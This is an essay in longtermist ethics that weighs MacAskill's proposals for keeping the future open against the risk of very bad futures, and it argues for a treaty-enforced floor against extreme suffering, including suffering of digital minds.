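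Several of MacAskill's other proposals would gain time or spread power. He would make ownership of anything beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. He would also slow AI development at its fastest stage. He prefers a coalition of democracies, or a single country with power widely spread inside it, to a single developer without checks. He also hopes that rivals will share, because a guaranteed 80% of enormous resources is better than an 80% chance of all of them.

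MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to care about finding out what is good. He argues that a slightly mistaken method of reflection may correct itself, whereas a mind with slightly mistaken values will probably try to preserve them. This is a good argument for preferring procedural to substantive values, though a bad enough method would make its mistakes worse. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want products that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy.

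### Openness as one value among others

Keeping the future open suits some conceptions of the good much better than others, though it sounds neutral between them. A religious community might believe that God has already revealed how everyone should live. In a viatopia its members could go on worshipping, but they would have to accept a world that treats their revelation as one opinion among many and encourages their children to question it. A monk who has vowed obedience might see no good in reflecting on his own values. Nagel's objection to primary goods applies here too, because wealth and choice are most useful to people with individual projects.

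MacAskill can reply that viatopia doesn't have to be neutral, only better than the alternatives for people who might be wrong. This should persuade anyone who seriously doubts her own values, but it won't persuade people without such doubts, who are often the ones who seek power. They see leaving the future open as a needless risk that wicked people will take control of it. Forethought acknowledges that refusing to lock in one's values can look reckless for this reason.

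A group that isn't moved by doubt may still keep the future open out of self-interest, depending on how likely it is to win a struggle for control. Suppose it values its ideal future at 100 and expects to get 50 in an open world, through trade and compromise. If it has a 10% chance of winning, the struggle is worth only 10 to it, so it should prefer openness. If its chance is 80%, the struggle is worth 80, so it should prefer to fight. MacAskill's point about the pie strengthens the case for openness if the group's first gains matter most to it, but not if it wants every galaxy as much as the first. An agreement to keep the future open is therefore easiest to reach while nobody is confident of winning.

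A more serious defect of openness is that a procedure that excludes nothing can end in cruelty. The Southlanders could reflect for a century and still keep the sheds. If many moral views are to flourish, the view that some castes exist to serve others will presumably be among them unless somebody excludes it. Slaughter would also continue during the reflection, and at the present rate, people would kill more than 21 trillion farmed land animals over 300 years of careful thought.

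### Why the essays set very bad futures aside

*Better Futures* offers little here, because it is mostly about making good futures better. MacAskill says people should take s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) seriously, and that for some values they may be the top priority. But he estimates that suffering should get only about four to ten times the weight of happiness, and he expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, noting that many people who worked on them concluded that they had no idea which actions help. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is usually more valuable, though he is far from certain.

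His numbers support this if one accepts his way of counting. Suppose a future achieves 10 of a possible 100 units of happiness and contains 2 units of suffering. If suffering is weighted ten times as heavily as happiness, it counts for 20, while the missing happiness counts for 90. But the missing happiness would have belonged to people who will never exist. Anyone who thinks, as Vinding does, that a missing happy life is no loss to anybody will count those 90 units as zero and the suffering, which someone does experience, as the only loss.

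The essays also make very bad futures look more likely than MacAskill seemed to think in 2022. According to Wolfendale, *What We Owe the Future* treated societies worse than extinction as vanishingly unlikely because they would require malice that nobody could sustain. By 2025 MacAskill was warning that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadists, and that such a ruler might never die. Factory farming requires no malice, and someone who isn't a sadist might still torture to keep a reputation for carrying out threats.

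### A floor against extreme suffering

One possible answer is to let people pursue any conception of a good future, provided that nobody knowingly puts or keeps another being in agony comparable to torture, without its consent and with no means of escape. This rule would limit what people may do without requiring them to minimise suffering. It therefore avoids R. N. Smart's objection, because a ruler who must not cause agony has no duty to end the world to prevent it.

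Most people would give up very little by accepting this floor. A hedonist, a monk and someone who wants to collect galaxies can all pursue their goals without torturing anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a case in which someone measures misery on a separate scale, and for that person almost no future could be mostly great without something like this floor. The floor would also rule out the cruellest threats. The main losers would be people who expect to gain from such threats, people who think the wicked deserve endless torment, and anyone whose business depends on suffering that the floor prohibits.

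Deciding where to draw that line is harder. The experts Knutsson cites disagreed sharply about chickens raised for meat, though not about caged hens, so the floor might close only some of Southland's sheds. Wild animals are another difficulty. A rule about what people knowingly do would not affect existing forests, but it might forbid seeding a new planet with wildlife, which some environmentalists would consider a magnificent future. Consent is a poor test for designed minds, because their designer can make them agree to anything.

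Enforcement would probably be the weakest part of a floor for digital minds. More than 170 countries have joined the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, even in wartime. Yet in 2014 Amnesty International said it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. The ban has still done some good, since governments now usually hide or deny torture, and courts can sometimes punish it. But it covers only human beings and mainly concerns officials. A floor for digital minds would have to apply to anyone with a large enough computer, and inspectors don't yet know how to tell whether a program is in pain.

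If each country policed itself, Southland would find nothing wrong with its own conduct. A world authority would face Hanson's objection to the long reflection, because an authority that can search every computer for suffering minds can also search them for critics. As a compromise, countries could inspect one another under a treaty, with no single body in command. This would miss more violations than a world authority would, but it would be much less likely to end in tyranny.

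The floor is also partly a form of value lock-in, because it is meant to rule out one kind of future for a very long time. Forethought warns that a world that commits only to minimal moral norms could slide into a much fuller lock-in. That could happen here if officials kept widening the definition of extreme suffering, or if rulers used the inspectors for other purposes.

An expiry date would reduce this danger but weaken the protection. If the floor had to be renewed every 20 years and each renewal had a 98% chance of passing, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 1,000 years without a lapse. A better arrangement might put an expiry date only on the inspectors' powers. The ban would stay in place, and could be repealed only after a long delay and by a large majority in most countries.

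The argument from option value supports a floor of this kind. Later people can repeal the ban if it turns out to be a mistake, though they will have lost some time, but if there was no ban and they discover that they should have had one, they can do nothing for the minds that have already suffered. This defence requires that repeal remain possible, so it supports a floor only while its enforcers are too weak to maintain it against everyone else's wishes.
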